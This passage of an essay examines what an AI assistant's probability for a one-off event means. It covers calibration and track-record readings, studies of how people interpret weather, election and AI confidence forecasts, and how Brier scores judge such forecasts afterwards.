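Bright Line Watch used its experts' record to adjust their forecasts for past pessimism, without needing to know what they believed or what the evidence supported. The track-record reading likewise uses the record to explain what the number means. It takes "72%" to mean that a method produced this number and that about 72% of the events to which the method gives 72% occur.

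On the track-record reading, we count all the forecasts in which the method gave 72%, even if the events are as different as an election, a storm and a merger. A frequentist would instead count elections that resemble this one.

One dry day doesn't discredit a weather forecaster who announced an 80% chance of rain, but a year of such forecasts can be good or bad. Van Fraassen (1983), in *Calibration*, used this example to separate whether a judgment is reasonable, which people should be able to tell when it is made, from whether later events vindicate it. For a bettor, vindication means not losing money. Van Fraassen proposed calibration as the standard instead, and proved a counterpart to the Dutch book theorem: a set of probabilities could in principle come arbitrarily close to perfect calibration if and only if it obeys the rules of probability.

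In one of his examples, someone in Toronto gives a 1/5 chance of precipitation based on an almanac, then looks out at a cold December sky and gives a 1/3 chance of snow. Snow is a kind of precipitation, so if it snows on a third of the days that get these two forecasts, precipitation must fall on at least a third of them. The two numbers therefore can't both match the frequencies over time. This gives a reason for coherence that applies even to a system that never bets.

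The statistician Philip Dawid pointed out in 1982 that calibration requires neither repeated trials nor a "true" probability of rain, because it compares forecasts with what happened. His *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* also proved that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run. If only 60% of the events the forecaster gave a 72% probability occur, the forecaster can't correct later forecasts for this without becoming incoherent. Dawid took this as a problem for the theory of coherence, since no realistic forecaster is so sure of their own calibration. Other people can make the correction without contradicting themselves, as Bright Line Watch did, but the corrected number is no longer the forecaster's credence.

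### Methods, umbrellas and totals

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) gives the fullest recent defence of the track-record reading. Höltgen argues that every probability is the output of a prediction method, which selects some features of a situation and feeds them to a model. The model can be anything from a weather simulation to a table of past cases. Even the odds on a die depend on this selection, because the gambler considers the die's symmetry and ignores the table and the croupier. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette better than the standard odds, and they used it successfully in casinos. Höltgen concludes that a probability is never a property of the event itself.

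On Höltgen's account, calibration over a finite set of events makes these numbers useful. He calls forecasts calibrated if they add up to the number of events in the set that occur. Someone who cares equally about each event can then foresee the total result without knowing which events will occur.

In his example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day loses 1 unit of utility, being caught in the rain without one loses 3, and the other two combinations lose nothing. If the probability of rain is *p*, carrying the umbrella has an expected loss of 1 − *p* and leaving it at home has an expected loss of 3*p*. These are equal at 25%, so carrying the umbrella is better whenever the forecast is above 25%.

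Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on 60 days and a 70% chance on 40 days. Someone who follows the rule leaves the umbrella at home on the 60 days, gets wet on 6 of them and loses 18 units. They carry it on the other 40 days, 12 of which are dry, and lose another 12 units. They could have worked out the total loss of 30 units in advance. Always carrying the umbrella would have lost them 66 units, and never carrying it 102.

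For this rule, the forecasts only need to have the right total on each side of 25%. But people have different thresholds depending on how much they mind the rain. To serve all of them, the forecasts must match the frequency of rain at each stated probability, which is the usual definition of calibration.

Foster and Hart (2026) prove a more general version of this connection in *Proper Calibeating*. Forecasts are calibrated exactly when people who take them at face value have no regret, for any bounded stakes. Regret is how much better they would have done by responding differently to a given forecast. For example, if it rains on only 10% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, people who carry umbrellas on those days lose 0.9 units a day, but would have lost 0.3 by leaving them at home.

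This suits an insurer that covers hundreds of plants, but the neighbour of one plant may decide only once whether to move away. Höltgen responds that people should judge the policy behind a decision rather than the single decision. But he concedes that someone who makes only a few grave decisions can't assume the forecasts will be calibrated over so few cases, and he suggests that they be more cautious. The neighbour has a weaker reason to trust the 4%, which is that the method has done well before.

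### From past forecasts to future ones

Höltgen also calculates how much a good record shows, treating all of a method's forecasts, past and future, as one population and the past ones as a random sample of it. If the sample contains *d* forecasts, the share of possible samples whose average error is more than ε above the population's is less than exp(−*d*ε²/2). The same limit applies to the share whose average error is more than ε below the population's.

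Suppose the method's probabilities are 20 percentage points too high on average. A sample with an average error below 5 points would then understate the true average error by more than 15 points. This would happen in at most 10.5% of samples of 200 forecasts and at most 0.4% of samples of 500. A method with a long, good record is therefore unlikely to be badly wrong on average.

However, errors in opposite directions cancel in this average. A method that was 20 points too high on sport and 20 points too low on politics could have no average error. Someone assessing the 72% forecasts has to check those separately, and there may be few of them. If events given 72% really occur 62% of the time, about a quarter of samples of 30 such events would still show a rate of 70% or more.

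The calculation also assumes that the past forecasts are a fair sample, but an assistant with a record on football and interest rates may next be asked about something quite different.

### Two calibrated forecasters

Even a perfect calibration record doesn't determine the probability of a particular event. Suppose 50 of 100 events occur. One forecaster gives every event 50%. Another sorts the events into two groups of 50, and gives 80% to each event in the group where 40 occur and 20% to each event in the group where 10 occur. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but they give different probabilities for every event.

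| Group | Events | Occurred | Flat forecaster | Sorting forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More likely | 50 | 40 | 50% | 80% |
| Less likely | 50 | 10 | 50% | 20% |

One forecaster gave every event 50%, and half of them occurred. The other gave each event either 80% or 20%, and 80% of the first group and 20% of the second occurred. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, yet they disagree by 30 points about every event. If the governing party's win was among the events given 80%, then judged by calibration alone, its probability was both 50% and 80%.

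If the forecasts were for rain, people with the losses in Höltgen's umbrella example could accurately work out their total loss in advance from either forecaster's predictions, but they would lose less by relying on the sorting forecaster. Those who relied on the flat forecaster would carry an umbrella every day and lose 50 units. Those who relied on the sorting forecaster would lose 10 units on the days given 80% and 30 on the days given 20%, or 40 in all.

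A forecaster can even become calibrated without knowing anything about the subject. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treat forecasting as a game against Nature, which chooses the outcomes. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, Nature can make the forecasts miscalibrated, for example by making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. But a forecaster who chooses partly at random can bring the stated probabilities as close as desired to the observed frequencies, whatever outcomes Nature chooses. Roughly, Nature can't exploit the difference between 49% and 51% without knowing which the forecaster will announce.

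Assistants don't normally work this way, because the trick depends on learning the outcomes as the forecasts go along, and an assistant may answer thousands of questions before any of them resolves. The result still shows that good calibration alone is weak evidence of expertise. Foster and Hart's *Calibeating* (2023) therefore recommends testing forecasters by their Brier scores, which also reward them for separating likely events from unlikely ones. The sorting forecaster scores 0.16 and the flat one 0.25, where lower is better.

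### Testing smaller groups

Another reply is to demand calibration within smaller groups of events. Dawid's *On Individual Risk* (2014) compares a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain with one who is always right. If it rains only on odd days, both are calibrated overall. But the first forecaster's 50% is not calibrated on odd days alone, when it rains every time.

Dawid's strictest test covers every group that someone could pick out using the information the forecaster had, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. He had proved earlier that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass it for every such group, the difference between their forecasts must shrink towards zero as the sequence continues.

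This largely explains the disagreement in the table. If both forecasters had the information that separates the two groups, the flat forecaster fails the test. If only the sorting forecaster had it, the flat forecaster made no mistake. Each 50% is then an average of 80% and 20%, just as the plant's 4% was an average of 1% and 7%. A user who can get the more detailed forecast should prefer it.

But the theorem doesn't settle the probability of any particular election. As Dawid says, the forecasts agree only "at infinity", and a forecaster could change any finite number of them and still pass the calibration tests. No procedure can guarantee calibration on all these groups. The tests also depend on how someone arranges the events into a single sequence.

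More detailed information also makes calibration harder. Dawid suggests that a forecaster might use only a few simple facts, giving up some precision for a better chance of being calibrated. An assistant that always gave governing parties their 60% base rate would be easier to check than one that used this month's polls to arrive at 72%.

Dawid's own conclusion combines belief with a track record. He would state a prisoner's risk of committing a violent act if released as the odds at which he was willing to bet. Others could have "some limited confidence" in his number if his earlier forecasts had passed suitable tests. He rejects any comparison with the prisoner's objective risk because he believes objective risks do not exist.

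### Making two forecasters agree

Dawid's result applies only in the limit, but a disagreement between two forecasters can be useful with finite data. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) describes a procedure called Reconcile, which the forecasters in the table can illustrate.

The procedure first collects the events for which one forecast is higher than the other by more than a chosen margin. The sorting forecaster is higher for 50 events, averaging 80% against the flat forecaster's 50%. Since 80% of those events occurred, matching the sorting forecaster's average, the procedure adds 30 points to the flat forecasts for that group. This lowers the flat forecaster's average Brier score by the group's share of all events times the squared correction, 0.5 × 0.3², or 0.045. The same step on the other 50 events subtracts 30 points and lowers the score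 by another 0.045. The flat forecaster's score falls from 0.25 to 0.16, and the two forecasters now agree on every event.

If two models disagree widely on many cases, their average forecasts for some large group must also differ widely, so at least one of them must be wrong about that group. Correcting that model's forecasts for the group lowers its Brier score by at least a fixed amount. Because the score can't fall below zero, the corrections must eventually end, and they end only when the models agree on nearly all cases.

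Comparing forecasters can also reveal what testing one alone can't. Roth and colleagues cite a proof by Alvaro Sandroni that if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities is sure to pass a test, an algorithm that doesn't know them can pass it too. Later researchers found tests that can tell the two apart when both forecast the same events. If one says 80% and the other says 50% on many occasions, the outcomes will show that at least one of them is wrong.

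*Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) calls this procedure a practical solution to the reference class problem. That seems fair for insurance or medicine, where there are many similar cases, but too generous for elections. Suppose we want a guarantee that two models will differ by more than 10 points on at most a fifth of cases. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the formula for the number of fresh outcomes required gives on the order of 100,000. This is a worst-case requirement, and 100 events were enough to expose the flat forecaster. Still, there are hundreds of comparable elections at best.

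Roth and colleagues stress that their procedure guarantees that forecasters will agree, not that they will be right. Two flat forecasters would agree from the start, so the procedure would leave both at 50%. They also discuss Kasey, a hypothetical person in the 1% of cases on which two models still disagree. They suggest that because such cases are rare, a panel of experts could examine each one, or Kasey could get the benefit of the doubt. Next year's election might be one of these cases, and the procedure would then provide no way to choose between the forecasts.

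### Which past forecasts count?

Van Fraassen noticed a problem with pooling forecasts of different kinds. Suppose someone gives rain a probability of 1/6, and then gives the same probability to an ace on each of a thousand rolls of a fair die. Their forecasts will probably be well calibrated overall, but that isn't evidence that 1/6 was a good forecast for rain. They could even give "no rain" a probability of 1/6, which is incoherent because the two probabilities should add up to 1, and their overall calibration would barely change.

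His solution was to extend a set of judgments only with cases that the forecaster treats alike, meaning that each attribute in question gets the same probability in every case. He was defining what could in principle vindicate a judgment, not choosing among actual past forecasts. Applied to actual records, his rule would exclude the die rolls, but also most elections, since an assistant will seldom give two elections the same probabilities for everything from turnout to the winning margin.

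A looser rule brings back the reference class problem. Suppose the assistant gives the governing party a 72% chance in an election eight months away, and a user looks up how its earlier forecasts of about 72% turned out.

| Past forecasts of about 72% | Forecasts | Came true | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| On any subject | 1,000 | 720 | 72% |
| On politics | 200 | 136 | 68% |
| On events more than six months away | 150 | 93 | 62% |
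| On national elections | 25 | 20 | 80% |

The new forecast belongs to all four groups. The assistant is perfectly calibrated over the whole thousand. But the user has some reason to take its 72% as 62%, because it seems overconfident about distant events, and some reason to take it as 80%, because it seems too cautious about elections. The narrowest group is again too small to show which figure is right, since a long-run share anywhere from about 60% to 90% could easily have produced 20 successes in 25.

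Höltgen's calculation implies that most large subsets of a calibrated set of forecasts are roughly calibrated too. But most possible subsets are arbitrary mixtures, while forecasts of distant events have something in common that could well affect the assistant's errors.

Höltgen argues that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem", because people can choose a method likely to be calibrated on the sets of events they care about. This explains why an insurer and a neighbour might reasonably prefer different methods. But it doesn't give the user more evidence, because if she cares mainly about elections, she still has the same 25 forecasts.

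The track-record reading still has an advantage over the frequency reading when an event is new. A country's first election under a new constitution has no close precedents, but an assistant may have forecast hundreds of other unfamiliar events. Its record on those helps a user judge how far to trust it on this one. This reading assumes that the assistant's skill carries over from one subject to another, which is often more plausible than assuming that the events are alike. A track record helps less with the plant, because serious accidents are rare. Even with 100 earlier forecasts of 4%, all calibrated, only about four of the events would have happened, which is too few to distinguish 4% from 6%.

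The user also has to decide whether the record comes from the same method as the current forecast. By Höltgen's definition, changing the model or the information it receives creates a different method, as would changing the exponent in the last step of the Bridgewater system. If a company has replaced the model behind its assistant since the thousand forecasts in the table, those forecasts came from the old model, and the user has to judge how closely the new one resembles it.

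## Which of these meanings do users rely on?

No one appears to have published a study in which users were asked what an AI system's probability for a single future event means. The closest evidence comes from research on how people interpret weather forecasts, election forecasts and everyday phrases such as "70% sure", and from experiments in which people saw how confident an AI was in its answers. Any conclusion about how users understand an assistant's 72% or 4% is an inference from that evidence.

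The evidence suggests that many people have no fixed idea of what a stated probability means. They can act on a percentage without being able to explain what it means, and quite a few take it to measure an amount, such as how long it will rain or how many votes a party will get.

### A 30% chance of rain

Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in five cities what that forecast means. They offered three answers: it will rain tomorrow in 30% of the region, it will rain tomorrow for 30% of the time, or it will rain on 30% of days like tomorrow.

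The researchers treat the last answer, "days like tomorrow", as correct. About two thirds of the New Yorkers chose it, but only a fifth to a third of the people in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens did. The most common choice in all four European cities was "30% of the time". People there most often picked "days like tomorrow" as the worst of the three answers, and one person in Milan called a percentage of days "most absurd".

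Someone who chooses "30% of the time" expects rain tomorrow and takes the percentage as how much of the day it will last. People can read the forecast this way because it doesn't specify what the 30% is a percentage of. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who told patients taking Prozac that they had a 30–50% chance of developing a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one. Many of his patients thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters.

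Experience with such forecasts helped only a little. People who had heard them for more of their lives were slightly more likely to choose "days", with a correlation of 0.2. The share choosing it didn't rise steadily with a country's exposure, though New Yorkers had heard these forecasts since 1965 and people in Amsterdam since 1975, while the mass media in Athens didn't report them.

The researchers also let people explain the forecast in their own words. Many restated it as "a 3 in 10 chance". Several thought that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain, and a woman in Berlin said that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black. A young woman in Athens imagined living tomorrow a hundred times, with rain in thirty of them, which comes close to treating the probability as a property of that single day. Many said they felt they knew what the number meant but couldn't explain it.

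The survey doesn't measure how many people hold the belief reading, because none of its three answers expressed it. Results depend a good deal on which answers are offered. In a 1980 study, 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, most of them students, chose among four explanations of a 30% forecast. Only 3% chose "time" and 3% chose "area". Most chose a 30% chance of rain somewhere in the area, and 39% chose the official meaning, a 30% chance at any particular point. Both popular answers repeat the phrase "30% chance", so people could choose one without deciding what a chance is.

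The experts don't agree on a reading either. Two meteorological researchers, Murphy and Winkler, used the belief reading in 1971. They wrote that a forecaster who says 3/10 is indifferent between $3 for certain and $10 if it rains, and that the forecast concerns one unique situation. The Dutch weather service said on its website that a higher percentage meant the meteorologist was more certain, but then listed how much of the country would get rain at each level. Gigerenzer and colleagues also use two readings. "Days like tomorrow" refers to a frequency among similar days, but the explanation they recommend refers to the times when meteorologists make this prediction, which is a track record.

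These disagreements had little effect on what people said they would do. On average, people who chose "days" said they would take an umbrella on an hour's errand once the probability reached 55.9%, compared with 53.5% for those who chose "time" and 50.6% for "region". The small gap makes some sense, since anyone who thinks rain is certain has more reason to take an umbrella.

But the thresholds are surprisingly high. In Höltgen's umbrella example, where getting wet is three times as bad as carrying an umbrella for nothing, the threshold is 25%. A threshold of 55.9% fits only someone who would rather get wet than carry an umbrella on a dry day, as some people may. Others may treat anything over half as "it will rain" and anything under half as "it won't", which they can do without deciding whether the percentage refers to days, time or regions. If users treat an assistant's number like this,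 72% means "the governing party will win", 4% means "no accident", and a rise from 4% to 9% at the plant would make no difference to the neighbour.

### Win probabilities and vote shares

People reading an election forecast could most easily confuse a candidate's probability of winning with her share of the vote. For *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Westwood, Messing and Lelkes showed 4,151 Americans a projection for an invented Senate race. Some saw a candidate's expected share of the vote, some saw her probability of winning, and some saw both. The researchers calculated both numbers from the same simulated polls, in which 55% of the vote corresponded to an 87% chance of winning. They then asked everyone to estimate the candidate's vote share and her chance of winning.

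| What people saw | Average estimate of vote share | Average estimate of the chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

The people who saw 87% expected a landslide and were 7 points more certain, on a scale of 0 to 100, about who would win. Among everyone who saw only a probability of winning, 8.6% gave a vote share within one point of that probability, compared with only 2.1% of those who also saw the vote share.

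Critics of the study have pointed to the last column. People who had just read 87% put the chance at 69.9% on average, so they look underconfident rather than overconfident. Both descriptions fit, because the answers for vote share and chance of winning are inconsistent. With polls as uncertain as these, a candidate expected to get 64.6% of the vote would be almost sure to win. In the whole sample, 38% gave the same number for both, which suggests that many people used one rough impression of the race to answer both questions. Some may also have had good reason to distrust the 87%, since several forecasters had given Hillary Clinton more than a 90% chance of winning in 2016.

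The arithmetic linking vote share to the chance of winning is also unfamiliar. If a candidate has 52% in the polls with a standard error of 2 points, many journalists would call the race a statistical tie, yet her probability of leading is about 84%. In the experiment's polls, a 72% chance of winning corresponds to only about 52.6% of the vote. A user who hears "72%" and pictures a comfortable win has misjudged the race, even if she knows that 72% isn't a vote share.

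Westwood and colleagues also tested behaviour in a game with 1,171 people. In each of five rounds, players belonged to one of two teams and could pay $1 to vote for their own. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Players voted less often as the stated probability moved away from 50%. When it was 20 points away, voting fell by 3.4 percentage points. Changes in the vote share had no detectable effect. The result hardly changed when the researchers left out players who had misremembered the probability, so confusing probabilities with vote shares can't be the whole explanation. People who remember a probability correctly may still take it as a sign that the contest is over.

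It's unclear whether this happens in real elections. In the survey, about 93% of people said they would vote whatever they had seen, which left little room for an effect, and a game with small stakes leaves out most of the reasons people have for voting.

Barnfield, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Forecasts on the Accuracy and Precision of Expectations*, used a real forecast instead. Just before the 2022 French presidential election, 2,934 voters saw one, several or none of these parts of a forecast by *The Economist*: the expected vote shares, the probability that each candidate would reach the second round, and those probabilities expressed in words.

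Seeing only the probabilities raised people's estimates of Emmanuel Macron's vote by nearly 5 points compared with seeing no forecast, and seeing only the vote shares lowered them by about as much. People already tended to overestimate the candidates' votes, so the probabilities made their estimates worse. The probabilities also widened the range of results people thought possible for Macron and Marine Le Pen. Westwood and colleagues found that probabilities made people more certain, but they asked who would win, and someone can become more certain of the winner while becoming less certain of the margin.

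Voters who saw both the vote shares and the probabilities were better at naming the two candidates who would go through than voters who saw no forecast. Neither number alone improved this significantly. So a probability can help people predict who will win, even while it misleads them about the votes. The version in words had little effect on their predictions of either.

When an assistant answers "72%" without a vote share, its user is in roughly the same position as the people who saw only a probability. Users who ask for the odds may be less likely to mistake them for a vote share than survey participants who read them in a paragraph about polls, but nobody seems to have tested this.

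### "I'm 72% sure" and "there's a 72% chance"

An assistant can state the same percentage as its own confidence or as a fact about the election. In 1982, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky drew a related distinction between uncertainty that people attribute to their own minds and uncertainty that they attribute to the world. They split the second kind in two, since a person can judge a match by the two teams' strengths on the day or by how often one has beaten the other. The three kinds roughly match, in that order, the belief reading, a chance for this one event, and the frequency reading.

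Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Comment on Løhre & Teigen (2016)*, tested which kind of uncertainty a sentence brings to mind. They asked 192 people to rate eight sentences that each gave an 80% chance of rain tomorrow, using two scales from 1 to 4. The first scale ran from the speaker's own opinion to objective facts, computation or consensus. The second ran from "most of the current signs point to rain" to "most of the time there are signs like this it rains". The table gives the average ratings for four of the sentences.

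| Sentence | Opinion (1) to objective (4) | Today's signs (1) to similar days (4) |
|---|---|---|
| I am 80% sure that it will rain | 2.08 | 2.33 |
| It is 80% sure that it will rain | 2.89 | 2.32 |
| I'd say there is an 80% chance | 1.81 | 2.47 |
| There is an 80% chance | 3.01 | 2.40 |

Removing "I" changed the first rating by about one point, while replacing "sure" with "chance" changed the second by only about a tenth of a point. Every average on the second rating stayed near the middle of the scale. This suggests that people hear "there is an 80% chance" as more objective than "I am 80% sure", but are barely more likely to hear it as a claim about how often it rains. Everyone rated all eight sentences, which probably encouraged them to look for differences.

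This study responded to five experiments by Løhre and Teigen, in which the impersonal wording also seemed more reliable to people. They would recommend a course of action at a lower percentage when the number was given as a probability than when it was given as the speaker's certainty. If users hear assistants the same way, "there's a 72% chance that the governing party wins" will sound like the result of a calculation or a consensus, even if the model read no polls.

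The choice between "sure" and "chance" does carry some information. Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016), in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, argue that people say "sure" about things they could in principle know, such as whether the Amazon is longer than the Nile, and "chance" about things that seem random, such as a coin toss. When 154 students chose the more natural sentence for events such as a team reaching a football final, they split evenly overall. But those who chose "I am __% sure" filled in 74.7% on average, compared with 53.2% for those who chose "I think there is a __% chance". This fits the plant example, since hardly anyone would say they were 4% sure of an accident.

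Listeners pick up the difference. Ülkümen and colleagues asked another 128 students to match each speaker in a pair with a line of thought. One pair was Colin, who is 70% sure he'll win a poker tournament, and Shane, who thinks there is a 70% chance that he'll win. The students tended to match Colin with thoughts about his own skill and Shane with thoughts about the skill of everyone in the tournament. On average, they made the predicted match for 7 or 8 of the 10 items, where guessing would give 5.

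By this account, "I'm 72% sure" suggests that the assistant has studied this particular election, and "I think there's a 72% chance" suggests that it has looked at how such elections usually go. An assistant may well have done both, and its choice of phrase may reflect only its training. All these experiments used human speakers, and Ülkümen and colleagues excluded statements by machines and prediction algorithms when they collected examples from two years of the *New York Times*. It's therefore an open question whether listeners draw the same conclusions about a program.

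### What "likely" means to models and people

Users who don't ask for a percentage often get a word instead. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 language models to turn eleven words and phrases, from "impossible" to "certain", into numbers between 0 and 100. They compared the answers with human averages from an older review of 20 studies.

On average, the models put the words in the same order as people did, and their numbers were usually close to people's. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. The human average is misleading because some people take "possible" to mean a probability near zero and others take it to mean about half. So a neighbour who reads that an accident at the plant is "possible" could think the risk is anything from negligible to about half.

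Apart from fixed points such as "impossible" and "certain", the models generally gave the words higher numbers than people did. This was true even of "unlikely", so when a model calls an accident unlikely, the neighbour may picture a smaller risk than the model would state as a number. The models were also more consistent about opposites. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but people's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to only 85%, compared with about 96% for the models.

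Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, reports more worrying results from his own team's experiments. Models and people diverge sharply on words such as "maybe", he writes, and the models' numbers often shifted when the prompt changed from English to Chinese. Changing "he" to "she" often made the models' estimates more rigid. According to the article's headline, chatbots mean 80% by "likely" while people take it to mean 65%, but Kejriwal gives those figures in the text only as an example of what might happen.

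The two accounts differ partly in emphasis, since Petridis and colleagues also found their biggest gap at a vague word. They tested words in isolation, but the surrounding sentence can matter. They cite earlier work in which models gave the same expression a higher number when it accompanied a statement the models treated as true, and this bias was much larger in models than in people. Neither study had users read an assistant's forecast and say what they thought "likely" meant.

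The wording of a forecast can also affect who seems to have been right afterwards. Teigen (2025) recalls asking people about two forecasters, one who said it was "possible" that oil prices would rise and one who said it was "not quite certain". The first phrase conveys a lower probability. But when told to imagine that the price had risen, two thirds of people said the first forecaster had been more right, apparently because "possible" draws attention to the chance of a rise and "not quite certain" to the chance that there won't be one. The second forecaster would have had the better Brier score. People should be less likely to make this mistake with numbers, though "a 28% chance of losing" may still leave a different impression from "a 72% chance of winning".

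### Doubts and confidence scores from an AI

The study that comes closest to asking users what an AI's uncertainty means used words rather than numbers. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. For some of them, half of its answers began with a first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but". For others, the doubt was impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but".

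| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without doubts | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Some impersonal doubts | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| Some first-person doubts | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | – | 74.2% |

Only the first-person doubts made a significant difference compared with having none, and they also made people less willing to use the system again. The researchers had assigned the doubts at random, so the doubts didn't indicate which answers were wrong. They still helped mainly when the AI was wrong, probably by prompting people to check.

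Kim and colleagues then asked the 186 people who had seen doubts when and why the system expressed them. Most (102) said the system could not answer the question, for example because its sources conflicted. Ten said the question itself was hard. A few thought the system was trying to avoid blame or to seem more human. The wording affected these explanations much as it did in the experiments on human speakers. Of the people who saw first-person doubts, 20.7% blamed the AI's limits, compared with 7.4% of those who saw impersonal doubts. The second group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question.

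The most common explanations are closest to the evidence reading, since they attribute the uncertainty to what the system could find. Kim and colleagues list no explanations that mention how often the system had been right before. But the questions had answers that someone could look up. People who believe that nobody can know who will win an election may explain an assistant's uncertainty about the result quite differently.

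Two more recent experiments used numbers. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, had 184 people solve logic puzzles with an AI that reported its confidence in each answer. Well-calibrated confidence scores improved people's accuracy by 20%, while badly calibrated ones improved it by only 2%, which may be no gain at all. People were more likely to accept answers given with high confidence, including wrong ones, and sometimes rejected right answers given with low confidence. They seem to have taken the scores roughly at face value. Any of the four readings could lead someone to do that, so the experiment doesn't show what people thought the scores meant.

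*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found less benefit. In one task, adding predicted probabilities to an AI's answers gave no clear improvement over the answers alone. People who saw the probabilities recovered from the AI's mistakes 37.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% for people who saw a language model's written explanation, but they also agreed with the AI less often when it was right.

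People in these experiments could work on the puzzles themselves, but a user who asks about the election has no solution to check the percentage against. She may therefore rely on it more, or dismiss it as a guess.

### Learning from experience

People can also use a number well without knowing what it is supposed to mean, if they see the outcomes that follow it often enough. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this with 200 people. On each of 50 trials, participants briefly watched moving dots, then saw an AI's judgment of which colour had the most dots and how confident it was. They said whether they thought the AI was right and immediately found out. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue.

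The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but its confidence scores followed a different pattern in each. For the group with an overconfident AI, the best rule was to trust it only when its stated confidence was above 75%. That group's accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten, and people with a well-calibrated or underconfident AI did about equally well by the end. The fourth group had an AI that was right more often when its stated confidence was *low*. Their accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of them never properly learned the pattern.

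By the end, most participants treated the score much as the track-record reading recommends. They ignored the AI's claims about itself and went by how often it had been right at each level of confidence. Before they had any experience with the AI, participants were inclined to trust it, and Li and Steyvers estimate that they expected it to be right about 65% of the time when it reported 50% confidence.

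An assistant's forecasts rarely give users this kind of practice. Someone who asks only about national elections, held every four years, would need two centuries to see 50 results. The neighbour who asks about the plant each January would probably never see an accident. Users could learn faster from questions that resolve within days, such as football matches, but what they learn might not apply to elections or accidents.

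## How can a forecast of a one-off event be scored once the outcome is known?

A single forecast's score depends mostly on luck, and few users will see enough outcomes to learn how far to trust an assistant. Organisers of forecasting tournaments, however, collect hundreds of outcomes and score every forecast.

Suppose one assistant gave the governing party a 72% chance of winning, another gave it 60%, and the party won. The first gets a Brier score of 0.078 and the second gets 0.16, where lower is better. But 60% may have been the better judgment. If the evidence supported exactly 60%, the second assistant's expected score was better by 0.0144, even though the first had a 60% chance of getting the better score.

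The 72% forecast scores 0.08 better if the party wins and 0.16 worse if it loses. These differences are so much larger than the second assistant's expected advantage of 0.0144 that it would take about 270 separate questions, with the same disagreement on each, for that advantage to reach two standard errors.

### A 5% forecast that came true

One outcome can reveal more if a forecaster thought it very unlikely. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven hard mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize for its solution. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one that year.

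In September, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for the motion of fluids. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, working with Anthropic's model Claude. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), independent mathematicians confirmed that proof the next day with several proof-checking programs.

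The leading forecasters' 5% scores 0.90, close to the worst possible. A hypothetical rival who had said 40% would score 0.36. The rival gave the outcome eight times the probability that the leading forecasters did. This likelihood ratio of 8 is the factor by which Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the rival, rather than the leading forecasters, had the right number for questions like this one. The resulting odds depend on how much a user trusted the leading forecasters beforehand.

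| Trust in the leading forecasters before | Trust after |
|---|---|
| 50% | 11% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 70% |
| 99% | 93% |

If AI had solved nothing, the ratio would have been 0.95/0.60, about 1.6, in the leading forecasters' favour. Five such failures would more than cancel one success for the rival. A rival who gives 40% to every dramatic event will therefore lose credibility quickly unless a good share of them happen.

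The ratio of 8 is also fair only if whoever chose the question didn't know the answer. People who give a 5% probability to each of a hundred events should expect about five to happen, and critics will naturally pick those five as examples.

The 5% wasn't obviously careless either. Scientific American described the Navier-Stokes proof as only the second solution to any of the seven problems, so the base rate was one solution in about 26 years, or 4% a year. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040, which is about 6% a year if spread evenly. The 60% now looks much wiser than the 5%, although the people who gave these forecasts may have held similar views about 2026.

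The score also depends on how the question is worded. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that nobody had collected the money by December, so a question about AI winning a prize would not yet have resolved "yes". A question on Metaculus requires an AI system "operating independently" and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. About 10,000 agents worked on Navier-Stokes, but several mathematicians coordinated them, so people could dispute whether that counts as independent.

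### Adding up unlike questions

Forecasters can get a more reliable comparison by adding up proper scores over many questions, even unrelated ones. The forecasts in this table are invented.

| Question | Outcome | Assistant A | Score | Assistant B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governing party wins | Yes | 72% | 0.078 | 60% | 0.160 |
| Serious accident at the plant | No | 4% | 0.002 | 10% | 0.010 |
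| Regulator approves a merger by June | No | 35% | 0.123 | 20% | 0.040 |
| City breaks its August heat record | Yes | 80% | 0.040 | 65% | 0.123 |
| Average | | | 0.061 | | 0.083 |

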